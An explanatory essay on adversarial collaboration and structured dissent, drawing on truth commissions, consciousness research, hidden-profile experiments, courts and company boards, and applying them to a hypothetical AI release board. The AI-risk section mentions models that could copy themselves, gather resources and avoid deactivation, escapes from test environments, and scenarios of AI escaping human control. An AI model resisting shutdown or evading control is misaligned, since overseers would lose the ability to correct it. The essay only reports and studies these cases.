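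The army dismissed the sympathisers' signatures as private opinions, which it could do because Aylwin had picked them. Their presence did make denial harder for ordinary supporters of the old regime, and Camacho Padilla credits the mixed membership with getting all the political parties, including those on the right, to accept the commission. There was little reason to expect it to win over Pinochet. An institution that sends its own delegate finds it harder to disown the outcome, as Indonesia's acceptance of the joint report shows, but it will bargain over the terms first.

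The terms of both the Chilean commission and the joint commission protected individuals. The Chilean relatives of the disappeared valued the report and agreed with its criticism of the courts. They also asked for the names of the people responsible, which the members had been forbidden to give them.

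## Rival experts working on one question, including the risk of AI catastrophe

The Chilean commissioners agreed more easily on who had died than on why the coup had happened. Some researchers have built a method, called adversarial collaboration, on a similar observation. People with conflicting views do research together and agree on the test before they see the result. They only have to find something measurable that their theories predict differently, without settling which theory is better in general.

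Most of these opponents differ in their beliefs rather than their interests, although a professor who has spent 20 years on a theory also has something to lose. Nobody in the projects below risked a product launch, a government post or a prison sentence. The projects' results therefore give a rough idea of what opponents can achieve under easy conditions, and a board that decides on AI releases should probably expect less.

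### The steps, and an early example

Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) set out a protocol in *Do frequency representations eliminate conjunction effects?*, along with one of the first attempts to follow it. In outline, it works like this:

1. The opponents state exactly what they disagree about.
2. They design a test together. Before anyone collects data, each side writes down what it expects and how it would interpret a result it did not expect.
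3. They appoint an arbiter, who records these commitments and controls the data.
4. They run the test. Each side may then propose another experiment, because people who dislike a result can usually think of a reason for it.
5. They publish together. The arbiter reports the agreed facts, and each side explains what it still disputes.

If one side refuses to cooperate at the end, the arbiter may publish with the other side alone, so neither side can suppress an unwelcome result by walking out.

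The dispute in 2001 was about Linda, a fictional woman whom psychologists describe to volunteers as outspoken and concerned about social justice. Many volunteers judge it more likely that Linda is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. This cannot be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Daniel Kahneman had helped make this error famous. Ralph Hertwig thought it would disappear if researchers asked how many women out of 100 like Linda fitted each description. He also blamed the word "and", because some people might take "bank tellers and feminists" to mean everyone who is either, which is a larger group than bank tellers alone.

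Hertwig proposed two clearer wordings, "and are" and "who are". Both men expected the error to vanish with "who are", but only Hertwig expected it to vanish with "and are", so that wording tested their disagreement. Barbara Mellers arbitrated. The error persisted with every wording when the questionnaire contained filler items, extra questions that make the key comparison less obvious. When the researchers removed these items, the error disappeared with both of Hertwig's wordings. Each man could therefore cite some of the results as support, and they published different interpretations.

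### Two theories of consciousness

The Cogitate Consortium (2025) tried the method on a much bigger dispute in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, published in Nature. Both theories try to explain what happens in the brain when a person becomes aware of something. In global neuronal workspace theory, a network that includes the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, broadcasts information to many other regions. In integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a system affect one another. Its supporters expect to find the structure this requires mainly towards the back of the brain.

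Leading supporters of both theories helped set the predictions in advance, and researchers committed to neither theory collected the data. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The researchers recorded brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors and, in some patients, electrodes inside the skull.

Workspace supporters had predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when an image appeared and another when it vanished, but the second burst was mostly missing. The researchers could tell from activity at the front what category of image a person was seeing, but could not recover some details, such as which way a face was turned. Supporters of integrated information theory had predicted that activity at the back would last as long as the image did, and it did. They had also predicted sustained synchrony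 between regions at the back, which the researchers did not find. Each theory had failed a test that its own supporters had accepted beforehand, but neither camp gave up its theory.

The angriest reaction came from outside the project. After the team presented its first results in June 2023, some press coverage treated integrated information theory as the front-runner. That September, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter calling the theory pseudoscience. They argued that the experiments had tested predictions made by particular theorists, not the core of the theory. Critics and defenders were still arguing in Nature Neuroscience in 2025.

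"Pseudoscience" was a harsh word for a theory whose supporters had just exposed it to a test they could fail. The complaint about the choice of predictions has more merit, because designing a test jointly does push people towards side issues. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a paper from a separate consciousness collaboration called INTREPID, explains why. A fair contest needs an experiment that every theory makes a prediction about. Early-stage theories may try to explain different things, so some need extra assumptions to predict anything, and their supporters then have little confidence in the prediction. The rivals may therefore agree on a test that matters little to any of their theories.

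The people who signed the letter had also had no say in the tests. Supporters who had agreed to the predictions found it harder to dismiss the results, but the rest of the field had made no such agreement. The same could happen on a body that governs AI, with companies or campaign groups that had no delegates on it.

### What participants say about it

Evidence on how participants find adversarial collaboration comes mainly from Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*. They searched the literature for examples and wrote to 87 people from 18 projects. Twenty-nine people from 13 projects replied, including three arbiters.

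Most of them found the work harder than a normal project of similar size. It took longer because opponents had to agree on what their terms meant and argue over choices that a friendly team would make without discussion. Some thought this effort helped later. Conflict was rarer than the name of the method suggests. The most common answer was that there had been none, and arbiters helped resolve most of the conflicts that did arise. One said the usual exchange of article, critical comment and reply was much more confrontational. A majority rated the result above their other work, and nobody rated it lower. Twenty-seven said they would do it again, although nine of those attached conditions, such as choosing the opponent carefully.

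Minds changed less, with about 34% reporting that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reporting no shift, and 41% giving a more complicated answer, often that each theory held in some circumstances. Nobody said the results favoured the opponent's theory over their own, and five people complained that the opponent had not moved far enough. The replies did not come in matched pairs, so the winners may have been keener to answer. It seems at least as likely that some people who had done badly did not think they had.

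These answers came only from people whose projects had reached publication or were close to it. Isch and colleagues found one collaboration that had broken down, after which the authors published separately, but nobody who had started a project without completing it replied. Suppose 40 pairs of rivals start projects, 20 pairs quarrel and give up, and the other 20 finish on good terms. A survey of the finishers would find no serious conflict, although half of the projects had ended in it. A founder therefore can't use the real survey to estimate how likely a new collaboration is to survive. It is better evidence of what the successful ones had in common. People were also rating their own papers, which weakens the judgements of quality.

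Besides settling technical points, the arbiters paused meetings when tempers rose, negotiated with the two sides in separate email threads and chased busy people to meet deadlines. One arbiter analysed the data and wrote up the results without knowing which experimental condition was which, to avoid favouring a side. The arbiters' effort may partly explain why participants remember so little conflict.

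When a theory's leading supporter refuses to take part, Isch and colleagues also suggest recruiting someone on the edge of that supporter's circle. President Aylwin did something similar when he seated former officials of the Pinochet regime instead of serving soldiers. In both cases the body gains a person who knows the other side's arguments and has less to lose by conceding a point, but the absent leader can still reject the outcome.

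### Twenty-two people on the risk from AI

The most relevant test for AI policy took place in April and May 2023. It followed a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. The median AI expert in the tournament gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, a generalist with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, gave 0.38%. Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. Some readers thought the forecasters had not spent long enough on the arguments, so the institute ran the 2023 test with fewer people and much more help.

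*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project that recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two specialists, and 11 worried participants. The worried group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. Both groups forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The project defined this narrowly, as either extinction or a collapse so deep that the population stayed below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

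Over eight weeks the median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median worried participant for 31. They debated on a private forum, and every two weeks each person had a video call with someone from the other group. On these calls they had to summarise each other's views and then look for the cruxes of their disagreement. Moderators ran about 35 of the calls and stepped in when exchanges turned combative. The sceptics also read a set of essays on AI risk and questioned experts from Google DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency.

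The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this modest convergence came from persuasion. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously. GPT-4 had come out just before the project started, and regulators were reacting to it. A fourth had learned that earlier human species fared somewhat better after modern humans arrived than the participant had assumed. A fifth gave more weight to futures in which AI takes control without killing everyone, and the sixth gave no reason.

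Initial estimates also varied widely around each group's median, from 4% to 65% among the worried participants and from one in a billion to 3% among the sceptics.

### How to score a crux

Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. To compare them, Rosenberg and colleagues measured how much the answer to each question would matter to a person by the expected change in that person's forecast.

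A forecaster who gives a 20% chance of catastrophe might think there is a 25% chance that some warning sign appears by 2030, and expect to raise the forecast to 35% if it appears and lower it to 15% if it doesn't. These numbers are consistent, because a quarter of 35 plus three quarters of 15 is 20. If the average were higher than 20, the forecaster would already have a reason to raise the forecast. One sceptic in the project noticed this problem in their own forecast. They guessed there was about a 50% chance that they would change their mind within seven years, almost certainly upwards, so they concluded that their current forecast was too low and multiplied it by ten.

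The score is called the value of information, or VOI. Here U is the catastrophe, C is a "yes" on the crux, and P stands for probability:

```
VOI = P(C) × D[P(U given C), P(U)]
      + P(not C) × D[P(U given not C), P(U)]

D[p, q] = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))
```

D measures how much accuracy the forecaster expects to gain by using the new forecast, p, instead of the old one, q. With logarithms to base 10, D is about 0.0264 after a "yes" in this example and 0.0036 after a "no". Weighting these by 25% and 75% gives a VOI of about 0.0093. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would have a VOI of 0.217 for the same person, so the crux provides about 4.3% of the value of perfect knowledge. Rosenberg and colleagues used logarithms because doubling a forecast from 0.1% to 0.2% often means more than moving from 15% to 18%.

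A question can matter greatly to one person without bringing two people closer to agreement, so a second score, the value of discrimination, measures the effect on their disagreement. It takes the disagreement between two people now and subtracts the disagreement they should expect after learning the answer. If their forecasts are a and b, the disagreement is D[a, b] + D[b, a]. A positive score means they expect to end up closer together, and a negative score means further apart.

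### What would change their minds

The best crux for bringing the groups together was whether METR, which tests AI models, or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. Counting two versions of the question, this was the strongest shared crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one worried participant.

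Blake and Yael are the aliases of one typical pair. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael put it at 22.9%. After a "yes", Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake only to 0.22%, widening their disagreement. After a "no", Yael would fall to 19.4%. Both thought "no" more likely, and overall they could expect the answer to remove about 5% of their disagreement, or roughly one percentage point. Most of this reduction comes from Yael's estimate falling if nothing happens.

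The table shows each group's median answers to six of the questions, with the worried group first. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row may come from different people and need not average out as one person's would.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of "yes" | Risk of catastrophe after "yes" | Risk after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar project finds the three abilities | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 22.8% / 0.1% |
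| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.1% | 32.4% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% | 16.7% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.2% | 18.9% / 0.12% |
| AI solves one of several famous open problems in mathematics | 10% / 20% | 20% / 0.12% | 23.8% / 0.1% |
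| US rules require testing before deployment | 80% / 10% | 21% / 0.1% | 21% / 0.1% |

Of the questions that would be settled by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The worried participants would become much less worried if prominent alignment researchers did, while the median sceptic's view would not change at all. That question was also the most likely to push the groups further apart. Participants probably assumed that if people whose reasoning they trusted had changed their minds, those people must have seen something important, but didn't assume the same of the other camp.

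Some popular topics of public debate turned out to be poor cruxes. Faster US economic growth before 2030 would not change the median member's estimate of the risk in either group. World economic growth of more than 15% in a single year before 2070 would matter a lot to the worried group, but participants disagreed about the direction. Ten of the 22 thought it would be a bad sign, four thought it would make no difference, and eight thought it would be a good sign because it would mean that people had kept very powerful AI under control.

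These rankings may be unreliable because each group had only 11 people, and a slightly different set of participants could have changed the order of many questions. People may also be poor at predicting their own reactions. The worried group's median forecast after a "yes" to a question about two deadly AI disasters in succession was 37% when members spent ten minutes on the question, but 17% when they spent about an hour. Members also said that most policy measures would not affect their forecasts much, but shortly afterwards several lowered their forecasts because of policy.

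### Four explanations for the disagreement

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four reasons why thoughtful people might disagree so much. One was that they had not listened to each other. But each group could list the other's best arguments in terms close to the other's own, and most participants were satisfied with their opponents. The report calls the evidence against this explanation "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another. "Moderate" seems right, since a person can summarise an argument without feeling its force, and some participants still complained of misunderstandings. Ignorance may explain more of the disagreement elsewhere. The sceptics in the 2023 project had done the reading and remained sceptical, but in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, those who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried.

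Different expectations about the next few years, another possible cause of the disagreement, explained little of it, since any single question that would be answered by 2030 accounted for only about 5–10%. Several surprises at once could have a larger effect, but Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask how people would react to them. The participants may also have missed the best questions.

The groups differed much more about the longer term, but both expected AI to outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100. The median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the worried group. They also estimated the chance that AI would do severe damage (extinction, the loss of half the population or very low human well-being) within the next thousand years. The median was 40% in the worried group and 30% among the sceptics.

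Their disagreement was about timing. The worried group put the probability of such an outcome at 35% before 2100, 3% in the following century and 1% in the rest of the millennium. The sceptics put it at 7.6%, 12% and 20% for the same periods. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the worried group gave a median year of 2045 and the sceptics gave 2450. The sceptics thought that robots would lag behind, some important tasks would still need people, and societies might decide not to deploy powerful AI widely. The worried group expected AI to speed up its own development, and thought it could act in the physical world through people and computer networks, without robots.

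The near-agreement over a thousand years is less solid than it looks, because it covers a much wider set of harms than the original question and nobody has a record of accurate forecasts over even one century. But it weakens the common picture that one side sees a danger and the other sees none, and several sceptics called their own low estimates worrying.

The last explanation was a difference in worldview, and it fits much of what the participants wrote. Sceptics multiplied the probabilities of the many separate things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out and got a small number, while worried participants did the same for the many things that would have to go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics trusted historical patterns and wanted demonstrations, whereas the others gave more weight to theoretical arguments because they thought history offered few useful parallels.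 Rosenberg and colleagues did not try to measure these ways of thinking, so this explanation is partly a catch-all for disagreement that the other three did not explain.

### What has happened since

One question in the table already has an answer. Participants forecast whether AI would be responsible for solving one of several famous mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, by 2030. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis found with the company's AI model, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The sceptics had thought this more likely than the worried group did. But going by their 2023 answers, neither group should now change its forecast of catastrophe much, and the median worried participant should think catastrophe slightly less likely.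 It would be worth asking the participants whether their forecasts have changed in this way.

Another result favours the experts. In the 2022 tournament, they expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, while superforecasters expected it in 2035. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, so both groups' forecasts were too late, but the experts' forecast was closer. It is much less clear that a better forecast about a mathematics contest makes the experts' forecasts about extinction more reliable.

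The METR question remains open. The escapes from test environments that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating bear on whether AI can evade control, but the answer is "yes" only if an evaluator concludes that leading models have all three abilities in realistic conditions. The wording may also cause problems. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study found parts of it confusing, and thought that if the model needed specialised hardware, meeting one criterion would take a team of human engineers. The question about compulsory testing is also open, since the US reviews described earlier are voluntary.

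Later exchanges between the two camps have been looser. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI rapidly escapes human control, while *AI as Normal Technology* predicts slow change of the kind that followed electricity. In 2025 the two groups of writers jointly published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in the magazine Asterisk. They still disagreed about how soon very powerful AI would arrive. But they agreed that it would not be a normal technology if it did arrive soon, that nobody had yet solved how to align it, and that governments should build the capacity to follow what AI companies are doing. They had no arbiter or joint test, but they produced recommendations that a legislator could use.

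In *Anti-debate Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball on AI policy*, Boeree describes another experiment. Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, and Ball, a policy analyst, first debated whether governments should regulate advanced AI. Each then had to make the best case for the other's view, argue against their own and look for new solutions. Boeree calls the format experimental, and no one has yet measured its effect on the speakers or the audience.

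### Working to a deadline

A short deadline alone would not rule out this kind of work on an official body. Eight weeks would fit comfortably within the Super Intelligence Force's 120 days, although the consciousness project took years from its first planning to publication in Nature. A body in a hurry could also start from an existing analysis of the dispute. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down the arguments about AI risk that prominent optimists and pessimists made on a podcast, and identifies the question each debate depends on. Staff could prepare something similar before the members met.

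Board members would need different cruxes, though, because they can't wait until 2030 to learn what METR finds. They need questions that somebody can answer in weeks. On the imaginary release board, the hospital network fears that attackers will use the new model against its systems, and the developer doubts it. They could ask independent security testers to attack a copy of a hospital's computer network with and without the model. Before the test, both would write down what result would justify a two-month delay. The developer could still vote against the delay after such a result, but it would be contradicting its own written statement.

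Delegates' interests make this harder than it was for the forecasters, who had no release date at stake. A developer's delegate gains bargaining power by insisting that no plausible result would justify a delay, even if the delegate doesn't believe it. The developer may also have privately run a proposed test and know that its model will pass. An arbiter with technical knowledge and access to the model could catch some of this, but the scoring formula can't, because it uses stated forecasts whether or not they are sincere.

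Rare but alarming events, which Rosenberg and colleagues call "red flags", may be more useful to such a body than high-scoring cruxes. An event that a person thinks very unlikely gets a low score, even if it would change that person's mind completely. But opponents can write a rule about it in advance, for example that releases stop for a review if an evaluator finds that models can copy themselves and resist shutdown. Sceptics who give this a 1% chance can accept the rule because they think it is unlikely ever to stop a release, while people who give it 25% gain a protection they value highly. Their disagreement about the probability makes it easier to agree on the rule. However, the rule has to be precise enough that nobody can argue later about whether the event has happened.

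People can also agree on what to do while disagreeing about how likely a disaster is. One participant in the 2023 study saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die, because both were "too damn high". A board that spent its whole term trying to reconcile the two forecasts would miss such agreement. It would do better to ask each member at what level of risk they would support a particular safeguard, and then check whether their own estimate already exceeds that level.

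When opponents still disagree after all this, scientists can publish both interpretations and plan another experiment, but the release board must either release the model or hold it back. The board therefore needs a voting rule and a default outcome that its members accepted before the test, and an arbiter who can publish the findings even if the losing side leaves.

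## How dissent changes decisions in experiments, courts and company boards

The forecasters in the AI-risk study hardly changed each other's minds. But disagreement can improve a group's decision even when nobody adopts the other side's view, because people who have to defend a choice bring up facts they would otherwise leave out. Psychologists can measure this improvement by giving groups a problem with a known right answer.

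### Facts that no single member has

In a hidden-profile experiment, the members of a group hold different facts and can identify the best choice only by pooling them. Garold Stasser and William Titus published the first such experiment in 1985. Their groups chose the best option 83% of the time when every member had all the information, but only 18% of the time when the researchers divided it among the members. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* and found that groups with divided information were eight times less likely to find the answer than fully informed groups.

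Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, tested whether disagreement helps groups make decisions. Students in groups of three acted as a committee hiring a long-distance pilot from four candidates. Each candidate had ten good or bad points of similar importance, such as the ability to concentrate for long periods or a reputation as a know-it-all, but no member saw all ten.

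| Candidate | What each member saw | What the three members held together |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and D (each) | 4 good points, 2 bad | 4 good points, 6 bad |
| C | 3 good points, 3 bad | 7 good points, 3 bad |

The researchers told every member all four of candidate A's good points but split A's six bad points among the members, two each. Each member therefore saw four reasons to hire A and two not to. Every member also learned all three of C's faults, but the researchers split six of C's seven strengths among the members, again two each. A committee that votes straight after reading will probably hire A, B or D. If the members first write every fact on a whiteboard, they can see that C is by far the best.

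After reading, each of the 447 students privately named a favourite, and the researchers used these answers to form committees whose members agreed or disagreed at the start. Each committee had to reach a unanimous decision. Problems with the video recordings ruled out 14 committees, leaving 135.

| Members' views before the discussion | Committees | Chose C |
|---|---|---|
| All favoured the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
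| Disagreed, and nobody favoured C | 46 | 26% |
| Disagreed, and one member favoured C | 42 | 62% |
| Everyone had all the information | 19 | 100% |

The second row is surprising because every member of those committees started out wrong, yet they did better than the committees that agreed. They did so because they talked for longer and covered more. Discussions lasted about 26 minutes across all the committees that disagreed, compared with 15 where everyone agreed, and members mentioned 71% of the facts instead of 54%. In one committee that agreed, members compared favourites and stopped when they found that they matched, without mentioning any facts.

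The benefit of disagreement alone is less certain than the benefit of having someone who supports the right answer. The rise from 7% to 26% is based on only 14 successful committees and only just passes the usual test of statistical significance. Stasser and Titus looked for the same effect in 1985 and found the reverse, with success in 12% of the groups that disagreed and 24% of those that agreed. Their result is weak evidence too, since at most 15 of the 57 groups had the mix of opinions the researchers intended. In a 2002 experiment by Felix Brodbeck and colleagues, half of the groups in which all three members disagreed found the right answer, and none of the groups that agreed did. But every disagreeing group included someone who already favoured that answer.

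### What rivalry does to the facts

Members of the pilot committees disagreed about the answer, but they all wanted to get it right. If they chose correctly, all three entered a draw for music vouchers, so nobody gained by hiding a fact. On the imaginary release board, the developer might gain a great deal by hiding a bad test result.

Toma and Butera (2009), in *Hidden Profiles and Concealed Information*, gave groups different goals but the same facts. Groups of three French students had to work out who had caused a road accident. All three had the same 19 clues, and each had three more that the others lacked. Together, the nine private clues cleared the three obvious suspects and pointed to a fourth. The students knew which of their clues were private. The researchers told half the groups to find the answer together and told members of the other groups to try to be first to offer the best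 solution.

In Toma and Butera's first experiment, with 30 groups, all three members named the right culprit in 93% of the cooperative groups and 33% of the competitive ones. In the second, with 28 groups, the figures were 85% and 22%. In the first experiment, private clues made up about 65% of the clues that cooperative groups mentioned and 38% of those that competitive groups mentioned. Competitive members were also less willing to rule out a suspect whom they or someone else had favoured, and this reluctance explained their mistakes better than the missing clues did. In the second experiment, mistrust accounted for both the smaller share of private clues and the reluctance to rule out suspects.

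Haste may explain part of the gap. Competitive discussions ended when someone claimed to have the answer, after about 131 seconds, while cooperative ones lasted 216. Toma and Butera note that the first person to propose the final answer in a cooperative group took as long as the winner in a competitive one, but the cooperative group then had more than a minute to check it.

Even if haste explains some of the difference, the two sets of experiments have opposite implications for a body whose members have opposed interests. The members will probably disagree at the start, which helps, but they also have reasons to hold facts back and to defend a position they privately doubt. The release board could reduce the damage by making the developer hand over all its test results before the first meeting, so the board does not depend on the developer's delegate to volunteer them.

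### Assigning someone to disagree

A like-minded body could try to get the benefits of dissent without seating an opponent by asking one of its members to argue against the plan. This role is named after the Catholic Church's "devil's advocate", who argued against each candidate for sainthood from 1587. The Church abolished the traditional post in 1983, and when it later considered Mother Teresa, it asked the writer Christopher Hitchens, one of her fiercest critics, to make the case against her.

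Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist who has spent much of her career studying dissent, thinks a real critic works better than an appointed devil's advocate. Her article *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) describes two experiments. In the first, people in groups of four discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. All of them favoured a low sum, and the messages they saw from the others were scripted. In some groups, one supposed member argued for a high sum out of conviction. In others, the same arguments came from someone the experimenter had asked to play devil's advocate. People who faced the sincere dissenter thought about both sides of the case, while those who faced the devil's advocate came up with more arguments for the view they already held.

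Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether it matters if a devil's advocate believes what they argue. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds with a dissenter who typed scripted arguments. In three versions, the dissenter had been assigned the role of devil's advocate, and the group knew that they held the view, knew that they held the opposite view, or did not know what they believed. Groups suggested more solutions, and more creative ones, only when nobody had assigned the dissenter the role, even though the words were identical. One reason may be that there is no point in trying to persuade someone who is acting.

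Nemeth's account gives the direction of these differences but not their size. The experiments also measured thoughts and ideas, and a group with more ideas doesn't always choose a better one. Devil's advocates did better in studies that scored the decision itself. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989) compared groups of middle managers working on business strategy. Groups using a devil's advocate made significantly better decisions than those seeking consensus, as did groups using dialectical inquiry, in which someone argues for a complete alternative plan. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups with free discussion, but they also had more personal conflict, which could make the decision harder to carry out.

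These findings are compatible, because the researchers compared the devil's advocate with different things. An assigned critic is probably better than no critic but worse than a sincere one. This slightly weakens the case for opposed seats on an AI body, because its founders could get some of the benefit by appointing an independent expert who sincerely doubts the plan, without giving a vote to anyone who profits from stopping it.

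### Disagreement in working teams

Dissent has a worse record in teams that have to keep working together than in laboratory groups, where strangers argue for less than an hour. Yuan, Yin and Sun trace how the evidence has changed in *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited*. Researchers had hoped that task conflict, meaning disagreement about the work itself, would improve performance even if personal quarrels harmed it. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) combined 25 samples and found a correlation of −0.23 between task conflict and performance, so teams that argued more about the work tended to do somewhat worse. A 2012 review of 95 samples found almost no relationship (−0.01). Yuan and colleagues drew on more studies and again found a negative relationship. It held for task conflict, personal conflict, disputes about who does what and struggles over status, although the results for task and personal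 conflict varied considerably between settings.

Senior managers are a closer comparison for a governing board, since they often argue for the interests of the division they run. Samba, Van Knippenberg and Miller (2018), in *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes*, combined data from 78 articles on disagreement about company strategy. They concluded that such disagreement damaged relationships among top managers and disrupted the exchange of information, which disagreement had improved among the students choosing a pilot.

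Failing teams may quarrel because they are failing, so these correlations can't show that the conflict came first. The studies of working teams also mostly measure how much people argue, whereas Schulz-Hardt and colleagues varied only what people believed before they met. De Dreu and Weingart offer a way to reconcile the two, noting that an initial difference of opinion seems to help but that the benefit disappears quickly as conflict intensifies. Conflict has much more time to intensify in a commission that meets for two years than in a student committee.

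### One judge from the other party

US federal appeals courts show what a single opponent can do in a lasting institution whose decisions have consequences. They usually hear cases in panels of three judges. Some panels have only judges appointed by presidents of one party, and others are mixed. Because judges are assigned more or less at random, researchers can compare the two kinds of panel almost as if they had run an experiment.

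Sunstein, Schkade, Ellman and Sawicki (2006), in *Are Judges Political?*, examined 6,408 published decisions and the 19,224 votes in them, mostly in politically disputed areas of law. Democratic appointees voted for the liberal side about 52% of the time and Republican appointees about 40%. The gap was much wider between panels made up entirely of one party's appointees, while judges who sat with two colleagues from the other party voted more like those colleagues. In abortion and death penalty cases, however, judges' votes did not change with the makeup of the panel.

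More moderate votes aren't necessarily more correct. Cross and Tiller (1998) came closer to measuring decision quality in *Judicial Partisanship and Obedience to Legal Doctrine*, because they studied cases where judges were supposed to follow a rule. Under the Chevron doctrine, which the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024, courts had to accept a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. They looked at decisions by the appeals court in Washington, DC, in the early 1990s. When the doctrine favoured a result that the majority probably disliked for political reasons, mixed panels followed it 62% of the time and one-party panels 33%.

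Cross and Tiller explain the difference by calling the lone judge a potential whistleblower. If two judges ignore the law, the third can publish a dissent that says so and invites a higher court to reverse them. The majority may follow the law to avoid that embarrassment, so the lone judge can influence a decision without persuading anyone or writing a dissent. The evidence for this is only suggestive. Doctrine and politics conflicted in only some of the cases, and Cross and Tiller had to infer what the judges wanted from the party of the president who appointed them. The lone judge may instead have persuaded the others.

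The threat of a dissent works only if someone with authority reads it. Pauline Kim (2009) studied sex discrimination cases in *Deliberation and Strategy on the United States Courts of Appeals* and found that panel members responded to the leanings of the other judges on their own court, who can rehear a case, but not to those of the Supreme Court, which rarely takes one. The threat also depends on judges dissenting sparingly. *Whistleblowing and Compliance in the Judicial Hierarchy*, by Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec (2014), presents a mathematical model in which a dissent is most informative to the higher court when dissents are rare. If a judge dissents from everything, the higher court can't use the dissents to pick out the serious cases, and the majority has less reason to comply.

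On the release board, one delegate from the hospitals could have a similar influence if the board had written rules, such as a ban on releasing a model before testers have finished a particular set of attacks. The delegate would also need the right to publish a minority report and a regulator or court able to act on it. If the board were told only to serve the public interest, the delegate would have no clear breach to report.

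### Political opponents on Wikipedia

Shi, Teplitskiy, Duede and Evans (2019) studied a much larger set of opponents in *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*. They analysed millions of edits to Wikipedia articles on politics, social issues and science. They estimated each editor's politics by whether the person contributed more to conservative or to liberal topics, and a survey of editors suggested that this roughly matched their views offline. They measured each article's quality with an automated tool trained on Wikipedia's own grades.

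Wikipedia articles edited by a balanced mix of committed liberals and conservatives scored higher than those edited by moderates or by people who all leaned the same way. The difference was largest for political articles, but it also appeared in articles on social issues and science. On the pages where editors discuss changes, the polarised teams had longer debates that stuck more closely to the content, and they appealed more often to Wikipedia's rules.

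These editors chose their own teams, so the mix of views may not have caused the articles' quality. An important article may attract better writers as well as people from both camps. People who hate arguing with opponents leave, so the editors who remain are unusually tolerant of it. Wikipedia also makes cooperation easier. Its rules on neutrality and sources existed before the argument began, and administrators can block people who break them. Editors can revise any article later, whereas a hospital that loses a vote on releasing a model can't undo the release the next day.

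The editors had strong opinions, but few stood to lose money over the text they edited. The study therefore supports seating people with opposed beliefs more than seating people with opposed interests.

### Workers on German company boards

In Germany, owners and workers with opposed financial interests have shared company boards for decades, under a system called codetermination. Larger companies have a supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers who run the business day to day. Workers elect a third of its members in companies with more than 500 employees and half in those with more than 2,000.

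Comparing companies with and without worker directors is misleading, because the ones with them are usually larger and older. In *Labor in the Boardroom*, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2021) avoided this problem by using a 1994 German reform. Until then, most German stock corporations had to give workers a third of the board seats, even if they had fewer than 500 employees. The reform exempted small corporations founded after 10 August 1994, while those founded earlier had to keep their worker directors. Two similar companies founded a few months apart could therefore have permanently different boards. To check whether companies founded after that summer differed for some other reason, the researchers made the same comparison among limited liability companies, which the reform didn't affect.

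Worker directors made no detectable difference to pay, the gap between higher and lower earners, or workers' share of company income. Companies with worker directors invested, if anything, more than other companies, although some economists had predicted that owners would invest less if workers could claim more of the profits.

This is good evidence about wages and investment, but little evidence about whether boards made wiser decisions in other respects. The effect was probably small for several reasons. With a third of the seats, workers lose any vote on which the owners are united. The board meets only occasionally and leaves most decisions to managers. German workers can also press their case through unions and works councils, the elected bodies that managers have to consult, so a few board seats may add little.

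Results from Finland are similar. In *Voice at Work*, Harju, Jäger and Schoefer studied a 1991 law that introduced worker representation in companies with at least 150 employees. They found at most small improvements in job quality and slight gains in productivity and company survival. According to their interviews and surveys, representation helped people share information but did not give workers much more power. A minority seat on an AI body might do the same, which could be useful if critics learned early about tests that went badly.

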